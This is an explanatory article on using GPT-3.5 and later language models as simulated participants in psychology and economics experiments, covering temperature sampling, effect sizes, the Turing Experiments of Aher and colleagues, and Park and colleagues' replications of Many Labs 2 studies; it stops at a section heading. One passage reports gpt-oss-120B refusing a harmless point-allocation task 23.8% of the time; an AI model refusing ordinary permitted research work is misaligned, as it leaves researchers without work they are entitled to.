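# Reproducing human-subject studies with GPT-3.5: adapting instructions into prompts, and the limits of replication

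## What it means to give a human experiment to GPT-3.5

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Around 2022, psychologists, economists and political scientists began giving these models the instructions from experiments designed for people and recording the output as if people had produced it. Each run of a model used this way is a simulated participant. Much of the early work used GPT-3.5, a family of OpenAI models that includes the model used in the first version of the chatbot ChatGPT. The main question has been how closely data from simulated participants match data from real ones, and for which purposes the match is good enough.

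Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, called experiments on people "slow, expensive and subject to ethical restrictions". They proposed that language models might serve psychology as mice serve drug research, as a useful model with known limits. OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text-davinci-003, one of the GPT-3.5 models, and a tenth of that for gpt-3.5-turbo, which followed it in March 2023. A thousand runs of a questionnaire that takes up a thousand tokens, answers included, therefore cost $20 or $2, while paying a thousand people a dollar each costs $1,000. Researchers can also give a language model scenarios that nobody could now put people through, such as Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which participants believed they were giving a stranger dangerous electric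 shocks.

### The parts of an experiment

A 1998 study by the psychologist Christopher Hsee illustrates the main parts of a human experiment. Participants read about a gift from a friend and rated how generous the friend was. Some read about an expensive scarf, and others about a cheap coat that still cost more than the scarf. These two versions are the conditions. The researcher decides by chance who reads which version (random assignment), so that the two groups differ, on average, only in what they read. The text that a participant reads, with its questions and answer options, is the instruction script. The generosity rating is the outcome measure. People tend to rate the giver of the scarf as more generous, which psychologists call the less-is-better effect.

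To say how big such an effect is, researchers often use Cohen's d, the gap between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers scatter around their group's average:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

If one group averages 5.6, the other 5.0, and the standard deviation is 1.2, then the effect size d is 0.5. Researchers usually consider a d of 0.2 small and 0.8 large. A statistical test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the conditions made no difference. A result is conventionally called significant when p is below 0.05.

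Replicating a study means running the same script on new participants to see whether the effect recurs. Most projects count a replication as successful if the new effect is significant and in the same direction as the original. Many Labs 2, a large project that reran 28 psychology studies, found the less-is-better effect again. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, give its d as 0.69 in Hsee's study and 0.78 in the rerun. Other effects disappeared, including the finding that reading about an orderly natural world makes people keener to pursue their goals, which had d = 0.49 originally and −0.02 in Many Labs 2. A simulated sample can match only one of those two numbers, so the claim that GPT-3.5 replicated the study is unclear unless it specifies which human result was the standard.

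To give an experiment to a model, researchers must adapt the script into a prompt that the model can answer in a form they can score. They add instructions about format because a model may write a paragraph where a person would tick a box. If the model reads only text, they can't run studies that depend on pictures or handwriting. Random assignment of people balances differences among participants across conditions, but model runs that all start from the same blank state have no such differences unless the researcher writes some into the prompt. Without them, any variation in the answers must come from another source.

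### How a model produces an answer

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token that might come next. When Griffin and colleagues gave text-davinci-003 the words "John took his hat and", the most likely next tokens were "left" (31%), "went" (19%), "coat" (13%) and "put" (12%). The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

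A setting called temperature controls how much is left to chance. For each possible token i the model computes a score z_i, and the probability of that token at temperature T is

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_k exp(z_k/T)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all possible tokens. Suppose a question has three permitted answers, A, B and C, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and ignore all other tokens. The probabilities are then:

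| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | below 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1.0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2.0 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software takes the most likely token, and a thousand runs should all give A. At temperature 1, the default that Park and colleagues used, a thousand runs give about 665 As, 245 Bs and 90 Cs. The 66.5% is an estimate of how often text like the prompt continues with A, even though the spread of answers looks like disagreement among people. Only data from people can show whether two in three of them would choose A.

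A temperature of 1 does not guarantee variety either. If the scores were 10, 2 and 0, the probability of A would rise to 99.96%, and a thousand runs would contain on average fewer than one answer other than A. Park and colleagues had planned their analysis on the assumption that about a thousand runs per study at the default temperature would vary, but in six of their 14 studies the answers to a key question hardly varied. They called this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered as uniformly as if the question had a right answer, on matters such as politics and moral judgement where people differ.

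### Which models were GPT-3.5

OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020 and gave the improved versions that followed technical names. The label GPT-3.5 became public only in late 2022, in an index for researchers that OpenAI has since taken down. A Microsoft moderator copied the relevant part in January 2023 in reply to a user's question, Machida's *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?* The copied text lists three models, trained on text and computer code from before the last quarter of 2021: code-davinci-002, the base model; text-davinci-002, which OpenAI built on it to follow instructions; and text-davinci-003, an improvement on text-davinci-002. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it wrote that it had fine-tuned the chatbot, meaning trained it further, from a GPT-3.5 model (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Whisper* then offered developers gpt-3.5-turbo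 as "the same model used in the ChatGPT product".

Researchers did not use the names "GPT-3" and "GPT-3.5" consistently. Park and colleagues call text-davinci-003 "GPT-3.5", while Griffin and colleagues call the same model "GPT-3". The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*, a news report on the model's release, uses both names in its headline. Anyone comparing two studies should therefore check the methods sections for the exact model name, since results labelled "GPT-3" and "GPT-3.5" may come from the same model, and two results labelled "GPT-3.5" may come from different ones.

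OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to OpenAI's index as commenters reported it under the LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. Scale AI, which supplied the feedback, confirms this in *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* Griffin and colleagues are therefore also wrong about the training when they describe the model as trained "without additional training using human feedback". In this method, people rank several outputs for quality, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its output scores well by that prediction. OpenAI used a simpler procedure for text-davinci-002, training it further on answers that people had written and on model outputs that human raters had given seven out of seven. ChatGPT, like text-davinci-003, was trained by reinforcement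 learning from human feedback.

This matters for simulated participants because raters reward good answers, while a realistic sample of people gives plenty of careless, mistaken and unpopular ones. The LessWrong post is a reason for caution about blaming reinforcement learning for the "correct answer" effect. It discusses mode collapse, the tendency of a model to fall back on the same few outputs. People had observed this in text-davinci-002 and attributed it to reinforcement learning, until it emerged that OpenAI had not trained that model by this method. The model might still have inherited the narrowing, since some of the highly rated outputs it was trained on came from earlier models whose training OpenAI did not describe.

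### The chat window and the programming interface

A researcher could use these models in two ways. On the ChatGPT web page, the researcher types a message and reads the reply, and each reply takes into account the conversation so far. Through the application programming interface, or API, a program can send text to a chosen model and receive the output, thousands of times if needed. The model has no access to earlier exchanges unless the program includes them in the request. Griffin and colleagues did their pilot work in OpenAI's "playground", a web page for trying out prompts, and used the API for the thousand simulated participants in their main experiment.

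The choice between the API and the ChatGPT page affects the data. Tabone and de Winter (2023) point out in *Using ChatGPT for human–computer interaction research* that researchers can set the temperature through the API, while the ChatGPT page had no such control and always kept some randomness. They used gpt-3.5-turbo to score survey comments, not to simulate participants, but their run gives an idea of the API's speed. It returned scores for 90 batches of about a hundred comments each in 72 seconds. OpenAI warned at the launch of ChatGPT that its answers could change if a user reworded a prompt slightly or tried the same prompt again. A single answer copied from the chat window is therefore one sample from a distribution that the researcher has not seen.

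The API also let a researcher choose the exact model version. The name gpt-3.5-turbo pointed to whichever version OpenAI recommended at the time, while gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 was a fixed version, or snapshot. The text-davinci models took one continuous stretch of text, with a limit of 4,000 tokens for text-davinci-003, whereas gpt-3.5-turbo took a series of messages. OpenAI has since withdrawn the whole family, and its *Deprecations* page lists 23 October 2026 as the last shutdown date.

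### Five levels of fidelity

Suppose now that the simulated data are in. Fidelity, the closeness of their match to human data, has at least five levels, and a simulation can succeed at some while failing at others:

- Direction: the effect points the same way as in people.
- Significance: the simulated effect also passes the statistical test.
- Effect size: d is about as large as in people.
- Spread: the answers scatter as widely, and in the same pattern, as people's answers.
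- Subgroup pattern: the effect is stronger or weaker in the same kinds of people.

In a hypothetical study, a charity asks 200 people to rate their willingness to volunteer from 1 to 7. Half of them read a thank-you letter first, and each half has equal numbers of people under and over 40. A researcher then repeats the study with 200 simulated participants whose prompts give the same ages.

| | People | Simulated participants |
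|---|---|---|
| Average rating without the letter | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Average rating with the letter | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| p-value | 0.005 | below 0.001 |
| Cohen's d | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Gain from the letter, under 40 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gain from the letter, 40 and over | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The letter raises willingness by a statistically significant amount in both samples, so by the usual standard the simulation has replicated the study. But the simulated d is more than six times the human d, mostly because the simulated answers vary too little. With the human standard deviation of 1.5, the simulated gain of one point would give a d of only 0.67. A standard deviation of 0.4 around an average of 4.0 means that about 84 of every 100 runs gave exactly 4. A charity relying on the simulated data would send its letter to everyone, although the letter has almost no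 effect on people over 40.

Each of these failures has occurred with text-davinci-003. For the less-is-better effect, human studies found d values of 0.69 and 0.78, while Park and colleagues obtained 9.25 from the model. On a seven-point scale, a d that large is possible only if the standard deviation is below 0.65, so the oversized effect depends on the answers varying very little. If every run gives the same answer, the standard deviation is zero and d is undefined. The direction of the effect was wrong in a study of tempting fate, in which people think a student is more likely to be called on in class after failing to prepare. The human d was 0.39 in the original study and 0.18 in Many Labs 2, but the simulated d was −2.49, a strong and highly significant effect in the opposite direction. The second experiment by Griffin and colleagues, which simulated a 15-country study of populist news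 with 7,286 participants, failed to reproduce a subgroup pattern. Among people, the effect of the populist framing depended on how deprived they felt relative to others. The simulated data reproduced several of the study's other findings but not that dependence.

Significance is the weakest of the five levels because it depends on sample size, and simulated participants cost almost nothing. A trivial effect of d = 0.05 is far from significant with 100 participants per condition (p is about 0.7) but significant with 10,000 (p is below 0.001). Few psychologists can recruit the 20,000 people this requires, but anyone with an API account could generate that many runs. A significant result from a large simulated sample is therefore weak evidence of replication until one compares its effect size with the human one.

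## Classic experiments rebuilt as prompts: the Turing Experiments

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, turned four well-known human studies into computer programs that write prompts. They first posted the paper in August 2022 and published the final version at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2023. They called the method a Turing Experiment after the Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer, because the whole procedure has to run on a computer. They contrast it with the Turing Test, which a machine can pass by imitating one person convincingly in conversation. A Turing Experiment has to reproduce the answers of a whole sample, so a model can fail it by making the simulated people too alike.

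Each program takes details of the participants, such as their names, and of the experimental condition, such as a sum of money. It puts both into a template, sends the resulting prompt to a model, and saves the prompt and the model's continuation as a record of one run of the experiment. The prompts contain no examples of how real people answered, because the model could copy them.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) have since turned the idea of writing a study as a program into a software tool, described in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*. The tool uses a language model to read a published study and rebuild it as code with two basic operations, showing participants information and asking them a question. Twelve social scientists tried it on studies they knew well, and together had to review 98 points it had flagged as missing, unclear or contradictory. Published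 papers often leave out part of the instruction script. Liu and colleagues recommend the simulated runs for checking procedures and trying out designs, but do not accept them as evidence about people.

Aher and colleagues number their eight OpenAI models from LM-1 to LM-8 in order of price. Text-davinci-002 is LM-5, text-davinci-003 is LM-6, gpt-3.5-turbo is LM-7 and GPT-4 is LM-8. The first three studies were complete before text-davinci-003 came out, so they cover only LM-1 to LM-5. Only the fourth study, on general knowledge, includes the newer models. The GPT-3.5 model that reproduced Milgram's findings was therefore text-davinci-002, and the paper contains no Milgram result for ChatGPT.

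### The ultimatum game, step by step

In the ultimatum game, one player (the proposer) receives $10 and offers part of it to another (the responder). Both keep their shares if the responder accepts, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. People typically turn down offers they find unfair, although someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

Economists often describe this with a formula that *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) applies to language models. That paper takes it from Fehr and Schmidt's work of 1999. A responder who gets x while the proposer keeps a larger amount y values the deal at

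U = x − α(y − x)

where α measures the dislike of getting less than the other person. Typical human estimates of α run from about 0.6 to 1.0. With $10 to divide, U is positive only for offers above $2.73 if α is 0.6, and above $3.33 if α is 1.0. The typical person should therefore reject $2.

Aher and colleagues simulated only the responder. Their prompt is an unfinished report in the third person. It first states that Ms. Huang had to decide whether to accept or reject a proposal, then explains the rules and gives the split, in which Mr. Wagner receives $10, keeps $6 and offers Ms. Huang $4. It ends with "Ms. Huang decides to", and the model continues from there. Models tend to repeat words from the prompt, so the first line includes the permitted answers, "accept" and "reject", to make other answers rarer.

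The program varies the names to make the simulated participants differ. Aher and colleagues took 500 surnames from the 2010 US census, 100 for each of five racial groups, choosing common surnames for which at least 90% of bearers reported belonging to the group. Adding "Mr." or "Ms." to each surname gives 1,000 names. The researchers paired each surname with five others, one from each group, and used all four combinations of titles, which gives 500 × 5 × 4 = 10,000 pairs. Each name is the responder in ten of them. Every pair is tested with 11 offers, from $0 to $10 in whole dollars, so a full simulation takes 110,000 prompts per model.

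The program does not have to draw answers at random. Aher and colleagues used what they call a k-choice prompt, a prompt with a list of k permitted answers, here two. For each permitted answer c_i, the program reads off the probability that the model would continue the prompt s with it. It then divides by the total for all permitted answers:

Z = Σ_j p(c_j | s)  and  p_i = p(c_i | s) / Z

The total Z is the validity rate, the probability that the model gives a permitted answer. Suppose that, after a $2 offer, the model gives "accept" a probability of 0.398, "reject" 0.597, and other words, such as "think", 0.005. Then Z = 0.398 + 0.597 = 0.995, and the simulated acceptance rate is 0.398 / 0.995 = 40%. A single request is enough to calculate this rate, which is the same as the rate over infinitely many runs of the prompt.

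Now suppose the two probabilities were 0.24 and 0.36. The acceptance rate is still 40%, but Z is only 0.60. The true rate would be 64% if all the missing answers were acceptances and 24% if none were. With Z = 0.995, the range would be 39.8% to 40.3%. This is why Aher and colleagues reworded their prompts until Z was close to 1 before they looked at any experimental outcome.

Dividing by Z also assumes that the missing answers would have split like the others. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found that this assumption is unsafe for a newer model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. When asked to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups, the model refused 23.8% of the time in one version of the task. Adding one sentence that described its personality cut refusals to about 2%. Two conditions that lose such different shares of their answers are hard to compare.

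For the ultimatum game, validity was high for most models, but only one of them behaved like people:

| Label | Model | Validity rate | Simulated responders |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-1 | text-ada-001 | 88.0% | tend to accept every offer |
| LM-2 | text-babbage-001 | 93.8% | tend to accept every offer |
| LM-3 | text-curie-001 | 99.4% | tend to reject every offer |
| LM-4 | text-davinci-001 | 98.6% | accept $0 about 60% of the time, $10 always |
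| LM-5 | text-davinci-002 | 99.5% | rarely accept $0 or $1, almost always accept $5 or more |

Text-curie-001 has almost the same validity rate as text-davinci-002, yet its simulated responders ignore the size of the offer. A high validity rate shows only that a model can follow the answer format. The acceptance curve from text-davinci-002 is close to human results, but Aher and colleagues took those results from summaries in two reference works, so the comparison covers the direction and rough shape of the curve. It can't show whether the simulated responders differ from one another as much as real ones do.

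The researchers checked whether the names made a consistent difference. If Ms. Huang was more likely than average to accept $2 from Mr. Wagner, she was also more likely to accept $3. Acceptance rates for different offers were correlated above 0.9 among offers from $1 to $4 and among offers from $6 to $9.

Acceptance depended heavily on the players' titles. When a woman offered a man $2, the simulated man accepted 60% of the time on average. When a man offered a woman $2, she accepted 20% of the time. Pairs with the same title gave similar results to each other. Aher and colleagues relate the gap to the "chivalry hypothesis", which predicts that men are more accepting of offers from women, though they note that human studies disagree about gender differences in this game. The p-value for the gap is below 10⁻¹⁶, which adds little with a simulated sample of this size. I read the gap as evidence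 that the model responds strongly to "Mr." and "Ms.". This could reflect real behaviour or a stereotype in its training text, and we would need human data on matching pairs to tell which.

Later models have not reproduced the human-like curve. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared four of them with human players. As responders, all except DeepSeek settled for less money than people did. The GPT model tested accepted as little as $1 in all 100 runs.

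### Sentences that mislead the reader

The second study used garden-path sentences, which are grammatical but easy to misread at first. An example is "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb. Aher and colleagues took 24 such sentences from a 2001 study. Many begin like "While the man hunted the deer", where the deer is actually the subject of the next verb. Each has a control version in which a comma after the first verb prevents the misreading. In the prompt, a named person has to judge the sentence, and the two permitted answers are "grammatical" and "ungrammatical".

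With text-davinci-002, simulated participants called the garden-path version ungrammatical more often than its control for all 24 sentences, and by a wide margin. Text-davinci-001 reversed this pattern for three sentences, and the two smallest models tended to call everything ungrammatical. The human figures, however, measure how often readers misunderstood the sentence. Because the adaptation changed the outcome measure, the study can support a match with human results in direction but not in effect size.

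### Milgram's experiment as a growing record

In Milgram's study, a participant had to give a "learner" in another room an electric shock after each wrong answer, in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. After the 300-volt shock he pounded on the wall and stopped answering, and an experimenter told the participant to go on. Such an experiment does not fit into one question with two permitted answers, so Aher and colleagues built the record up in stages. It opens with a description of the laboratory at Yale and a short practice round. At each stage the program then does the following:

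1. It adds a fixed passage that gives the voltage and the learner's behaviour.
2. It adds the participant's name on a new line, so that the model will describe what that person does.
3. It lets the model write freely and keeps the first sentence.
4. It puts that sentence into a separate two-choice prompt about whether the participant stopped the experiment. If the probability of "stop" is above 0.5, the run ends.
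5. It uses another two-choice prompt to classify whether the participant gave the shock. After a refusal it adds one of the experimenter's scripted demands, such as "please continue", and tries the stage again. A fifth refusal at the same stage ends the run.

The language model both writes the participant's actions and classifies them. Step 4 was added after pilot runs in which the model kept writing that the participant had ended the experiment, but the program continued.

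The sample was 100 participants with different names, all simulated by text-davinci-002. Of these, 75 went to 450 volts, against 26 of Milgram's 40 (65%). With only 40 people, the margin of error on the human figure runs from about 50% to 80%, so 75% is compatible with it, but so are many other results. Eighteen simulated participants stopped after the 300-volt shock, which was also where Milgram's participants most often stopped before the end, with five doing so. In their conference slides, Aher and colleagues point out that people asked to guess the outcome expected between 0% and 3% to go to the end. The model's rate was much closer to Milgram's result than to these guesses. This is evidence against the idea that the model merely repeats common opinion, though a model trained on accounts of Milgram's result would do equally well.

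The individual records make me more cautious than the totals do. The practice round contains a sentence in which the participant shocks the learner "and moves on to the next question". In the record of one participant, Mr. Lopez, the model repeats that sentence, with the new voltage, after every wrong answer up to 300 volts. Much of the obedience may therefore come from the model continuing a repetitive text. The pattern breaks exactly where the program's wording changes, as the learner starts pounding on the wall. Real people faced the same change at the same point, so the data can't show whether the model was simulating their response to the pounding or just following the change in wording.

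The coding is also loose. Mr. Lopez gives one last shock at 405 volts and runs out of the room in a panic, but the program moves on to 420 volts. In two of the 25 runs that ended early, the experimenter stops a participant who is trying to give the shock, and in another the participant only looks at the experimenter, who nods. A human coder would be unlikely to count these three as defiance.

*Assessing Social Alignment* (2024) repeated the simulation but left out its results for three later models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because they did not follow the set-up consistently.

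### Newly written versions

Aher and colleagues accept that the models' training data almost certainly included descriptions of these famous experiments, so they wrote new material for three of the four studies: 24 garden-path sentences with controls, five general-knowledge questions and an obedience scenario.

In the new scenario, the participant believes that the study is about which voices keep a sleepy driver awake. Whenever the driver drives dangerously, the participant has to press a button that briefly submerges the driver in water. After the 20th submersion the driver pulls over and honks her horn, and after the 22nd she falls silent. Again, 75 of 100 participants were obedient, with 12 stopping after the 20th submersion and seven after the 22nd. The exact match with the first simulation is partly luck, because in three of the 25 runs that the program classed as ended by the participant,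 the last sentence describes only the participant pressing the button and submerging the driver. With the new garden-path sentences, the main effect appeared again, but the order of difficulty of the two verb types was reversed.

The effects persisted under the new wording, so text-davinci-002 was not simply reproducing memorised sentences. But the driver scenario keeps the structure of Milgram's experiment, with 30 steps, an insistent experimenter and a victim who changes behaviour at step 20. A model could still have learned how such a story goes. Aher and colleagues concede that some similarity is unavoidable if the new scenario is to test the same behaviour.

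In 2026, Bose tested models on Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people give the same obviously wrong answer before the participant's turn. When the prompt named the experiment and described the participant as agreeable, Llama 3.3 70B went along with the group 46.2% of the time on the textbook line-judging task but 3.8% of the time when invented symbols replaced the lines. This suggests that it was recalling the specific experiment. Gpt-oss-120B's rate fell only from 96.7% to 85.8%. But when the prompt neither named the experiment nor described a personality, gpt-oss-120B never conformed on either version. Its conformity survived new content but still depended on being told which experiment it was in. New wording can reveal that a model has memorised a text, but it can't rule out that the model knows what result such a study should give.

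### Hyper-accuracy

The fourth study was the clearest failure. It concerned the wisdom of crowds, the finding that the median estimate of a large group is often better than most individual estimates. In 1907 Francis Galton reported 787 guesses of the weight of an ox. Their median was off by nine pounds, less than 1%, although the middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds.

Aher and colleagues took five general-knowledge questions from a 2013 study of 52 people and added five of their own. They used 1,500 names, this time adding the gender-neutral title "Mx." They wrote in the prompt that the person could not look anything up and had to make a best guess if unsure, and left a blank for a whole number. For the five older questions, the table gives the median answer, with the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the answers) in brackets. Davinci is the original GPT-3, without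 the later training to follow instructions.

| Question | True answer | People | davinci | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (180) | 206 (0) |
| Melting point of aluminium, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) | 660 (0) |
| 100 °C in degrees Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 212 (0) | 212 (0) |
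| Days in a year on Mars | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 366 (322) | 687 (0) |
| Speed of sound in air, m/s | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 340 (2) | 343 (0) |

With text-davinci-003, the median was exactly right on all ten questions and the interquartile range was zero, so at least half of the simulated participants gave the identical correct answer. The results were the same for gpt-3.5-turbo, and GPT-4 differed only in rounding the speeds of sound and light. Aher and colleagues called this the hyper-accuracy distortion. When most simulated participants already know the melting point of aluminium, averaging isn't needed to find it, so the simulation doesn't reproduce the intended phenomenon.

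Simulated participants can give similar answers that are wrong. When asked how many chromosomes a dog has, most of text-davinci-002's simulated participants answered 38, but the correct number is 78. Park and colleagues later got near-identical answers from text-davinci-003 on political and moral questions. Knowledge of a correct answer can't explain that uniformity either, because those questions had none.

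Aher and colleagues suspected that alignment, the further training that makes a model more helpful and truthful, caused the distortion. Their evidence is that the distortion grows from davinci through text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003. This trend fits their explanation, but OpenAI had not published the details of these models. Text-davinci-002 was also built on a newer base model than text-davinci-001, and more knowledge in the base model could produce the same trend.

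The distortion also matters outside the laboratory. Aher and colleagues had GPT-4 write a story about a five-year-old wondering how long a trip to the moon would take. In the story, the girl divides 238,900 miles by 60 miles per hour, gets 3,982 hours, and converts this to 166 days. Tutoring software that modeled children this way would be wrong about what its pupils find hard.

More capable models have so far made the problem worse. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites work from 2024 that tested whether simulated students answer more accurately as the prompt raises their ability. On a science test, GPT-3.5 scored 0.86 on this measure and GPT-4 scored 0.74. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared simulated pupils with 2,359 Norwegian children who took reading tests. The children got 69% of the questions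 right. Six models, told to answer as a typical ten- or eleven-year-old who may make mistakes, got between 96% and 99%. The stronger of two Gemini models was further from the children than the weaker one. Even random guessing produced a distribution of scores closer to the children's than any model did.

The same fault also appears outside tests. Anchoring is the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. On an index where 0 means no pull and 1 means copying the number, people score about 0.49. Bose measured 0 for gpt-oss-120B on general-knowledge quantities and between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented ones. People often half-know an answer and rely on the anchor for the rest, whereas the model either ignored the anchor or came close to copying it.

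In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) found a related pattern in conversation. Huang took real chats in which an AI assistant had agreed with a user's claim, and had a GPT-6 model write the user's next message. When another model judged the claim wrong, the simulated user disputed the assistant's agreement 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. The simulated user was often correcting the opinion it was meant to hold. Two Claude models reacted to agreement and disagreement more like real users, though they too objected more often when the assistant was judged wrong.

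Instructions alone have done little to fix this. When Huang told the GPT-6 model to use only what the user had shown, disputes of this kind fell from 57% to 41%, still far above the human rate. Balog and Bakken got further by restricting the information the model had. Their program has the model note at most four facts from the text, removes the text, and then asks the questions. For Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, a smaller model, this cut the gap in average score between simulated and real pupils from 28.5 percentage points to 3.1. But the simulated pupils often got different questions wrong than the real children did. The correlation between which questions each group found hard was only 0.30, compared with 0.90 between two groups of real children.

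## Fourteen psychology studies repeated with GPT-3.5 under a preregistered plan

Aher and colleagues had chosen their own four studies, all famous, whereas Park and colleagues used a set that other researchers had put together. Park and colleagues also preregistered their work by filing their hypotheses and statistical tests on the Open Science Framework, a public archive, before collecting any data. Anyone can therefore check whether the analysis changed once the answers were in.

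The fourteen studies came from *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), which reran 28 published findings with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. About half of the project's 125 samples did each study. Fifteen of the 28 effects (54%) were statistically significant in the original direction. With so many participants, the project could measure human effects precisely. For the less-is-better effect, the 95% confidence interval for the effect size d (roughly the range of values compatible with the data) ran from 0.74 to 0.83. In Hsee's original study, with 83 participants, it ran from 0.24 to 1.13.

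### Turning the surveys into prompts

Text-davinci-003 reads only text, so Park and colleagues dropped 14 of the 28 studies before collecting data. The dropped studies used pictures, compared samples from different countries, relied on handwriting or fonts, or had some other part that could not be put in a prompt. The researchers think a prompt could describe the pictures in words, but chose not to search for such descriptions by trial and error. The remaining 14 studies are therefore not a random sample of the 28.

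Each prompt opens with instructions to replace a blank with one capital letter and stop. The survey follows, then a checklist for confirming that the answer is in place and is exactly one letter long. The prompt ends with the words "Question 1 (Multiple choice):", so that a single letter is the natural continuation. The opening also includes an instruction to work "step by step", although this format leaves no room for any steps. The prompt doesn't describe the person who is supposed to be answering.

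The researchers collected between 1,020 and 1,040 runs per study at temperature 1, with 520 per condition in studies that had two. Each API request returned ten independent completions of the same prompt. A script then discarded runs with missing answers or with characters that were not among the options. This removed 234 of the 14,510 runs (under 2%), leaving 14,276. A single study about child custody accounted for 183 of the discarded runs and lost 18% of its sample.

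Two prompts contained mistakes. The prompt for a survey on politics and morality omitted the question about the participant's own politics, which the researchers noticed only after analysing the data. In another study, the checklist gave the number of questions as three instead of two. The researchers corrected and reran both. They also put the 15 moral questions in the politics survey in one fixed order, although people had answered them in random order, reasoning that nobody could cover all 1.3 trillion possible orders. Randomizing the order for each request would have been enough.

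### Eight results beside the human ones

Eight of the 14 studies produced data suitable for the planned tests. The effect sizes below are d values, except those marked q, which measure the difference between two correlations.

| Finding | Original | *Many Labs 2* | Simulated | Simulated result replicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less-is-better | 0.69 | 0.78 | 9.25 | both |
| False consensus (traffic ticket) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.27 | both |
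| Choosing versus rejecting a parent | 0.35 | −0.13 | 2.11 | original only |
| Orderly world and goal pursuit | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.06 | rerun only |
| "Consumers" and trust | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.11 | neither |
| Tempting fate | 0.39 | 0.18 | −2.49 | neither |
| Disgust and judgments of gay kissing | q = 0.70 | −0.02 | −0.58 | neither |
| Order of satisfaction questions | q = 0.48 | q = −0.07 | q = 0.06 | neither |

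The simulated data replicated three of the eight original findings (37.5%) and three of the eight results from the human rerun. The human rerun had replicated four of the same eight original findings (50%).

The closest match in effect size is the study in which people read about a water shortage and learned that the others affected were either "consumers" or "individuals". Its d is 0.11 in the simulation and 0.12 in *Many Labs 2*, but the averages that Park and colleagues report run in opposite directions. People trusted consumers less than individuals to save water (3.92 against 4.10 on a seven-point scale), while the simulated participants trusted them very slightly more (3.40 against 3.34). The simulated difference was not significant, but the test had low power. With 520 runs per condition and a true d of 0.12, it would reach significance only about half the time.

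In the tempting-fate study, people rated the prepared student's chance of being called on at 4.14 and the unprepared student's at 4.58. GPT-3.5 reversed this order, with average ratings of 4.75 and 1.99. The reversal comes mostly from the unprepared condition, since the ratings for the prepared student were fairly close to the human ones.

The custody study also gave an odd result. Some participants chose which of two parents should get custody, and others chose which should be denied it. One parent was average in every respect, and the other had strong good and bad points. If people answered consistently, the shares of the two groups choosing this parent would add up to 100%. They added up to 119% in the original study and 93% in the rerun. In the simulation they added up to 195.8%, because nearly every run asked to award custody chose this parent, and so did every run asked to deny it.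 This counts as a replication of the original finding, but a model that favoured one position on the list would also give a total near 200%, and the researchers did not swap the order of the parents to check.

Another study asked how satisfied people were with their relationship and with their life as a whole. In the rerun with people, the two answers had a correlation of about 0.4. In the simulated data the correlation was between −0.45 and −0.49, so runs with higher relationship satisfaction tended to have lower life satisfaction. Because of this, the runs would not have resembled a set of individuals even if every average had been right.

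### How a narrow spread inflates an effect

Cohen's d grows when answers bunch together, even if the gap between the averages stays the same. In the rerun of the less-is-better study, people gave the scarf 5.50 and the coat 4.61, a gap of 0.89, and the standard deviation was about 1.14:

d = 0.89 / 1.14 = 0.78

The simulated answers had a standard deviation of about 0.21, which would give the human gap a d of 4.2. The simulated d was 9.25 because the gap was also larger, at 1.98. With the human standard deviation, that larger gap would give a d of 1.74. The model therefore made the gap about twice as large, and the narrow spread of its answers multiplied d by another five.

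The traffic-ticket study shows the same thing more clearly. It tests the false consensus effect, people's tendency to think that others would choose as they do. Participants say whether they would pay a fine or contest it in court, then estimate how many others would pay.

| | Estimate by those who would pay | Estimate by those who would go to court | Gap | Standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
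| People | 72.5% | 48.8% | 23.7 | 25.0 | 0.95 |
| Simulated participants | 73.1% | 58.7% | 14.4 | 11.3 | 1.27 |

The simulated false-consensus bias is about 40% weaker than the human one, but its d is a third larger, so comparing only the effect sizes would make the model look more prone to false consensus than people are. The simulated d falls to 0.58 when calculated with the human standard deviation.

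### Six studies with almost no variation

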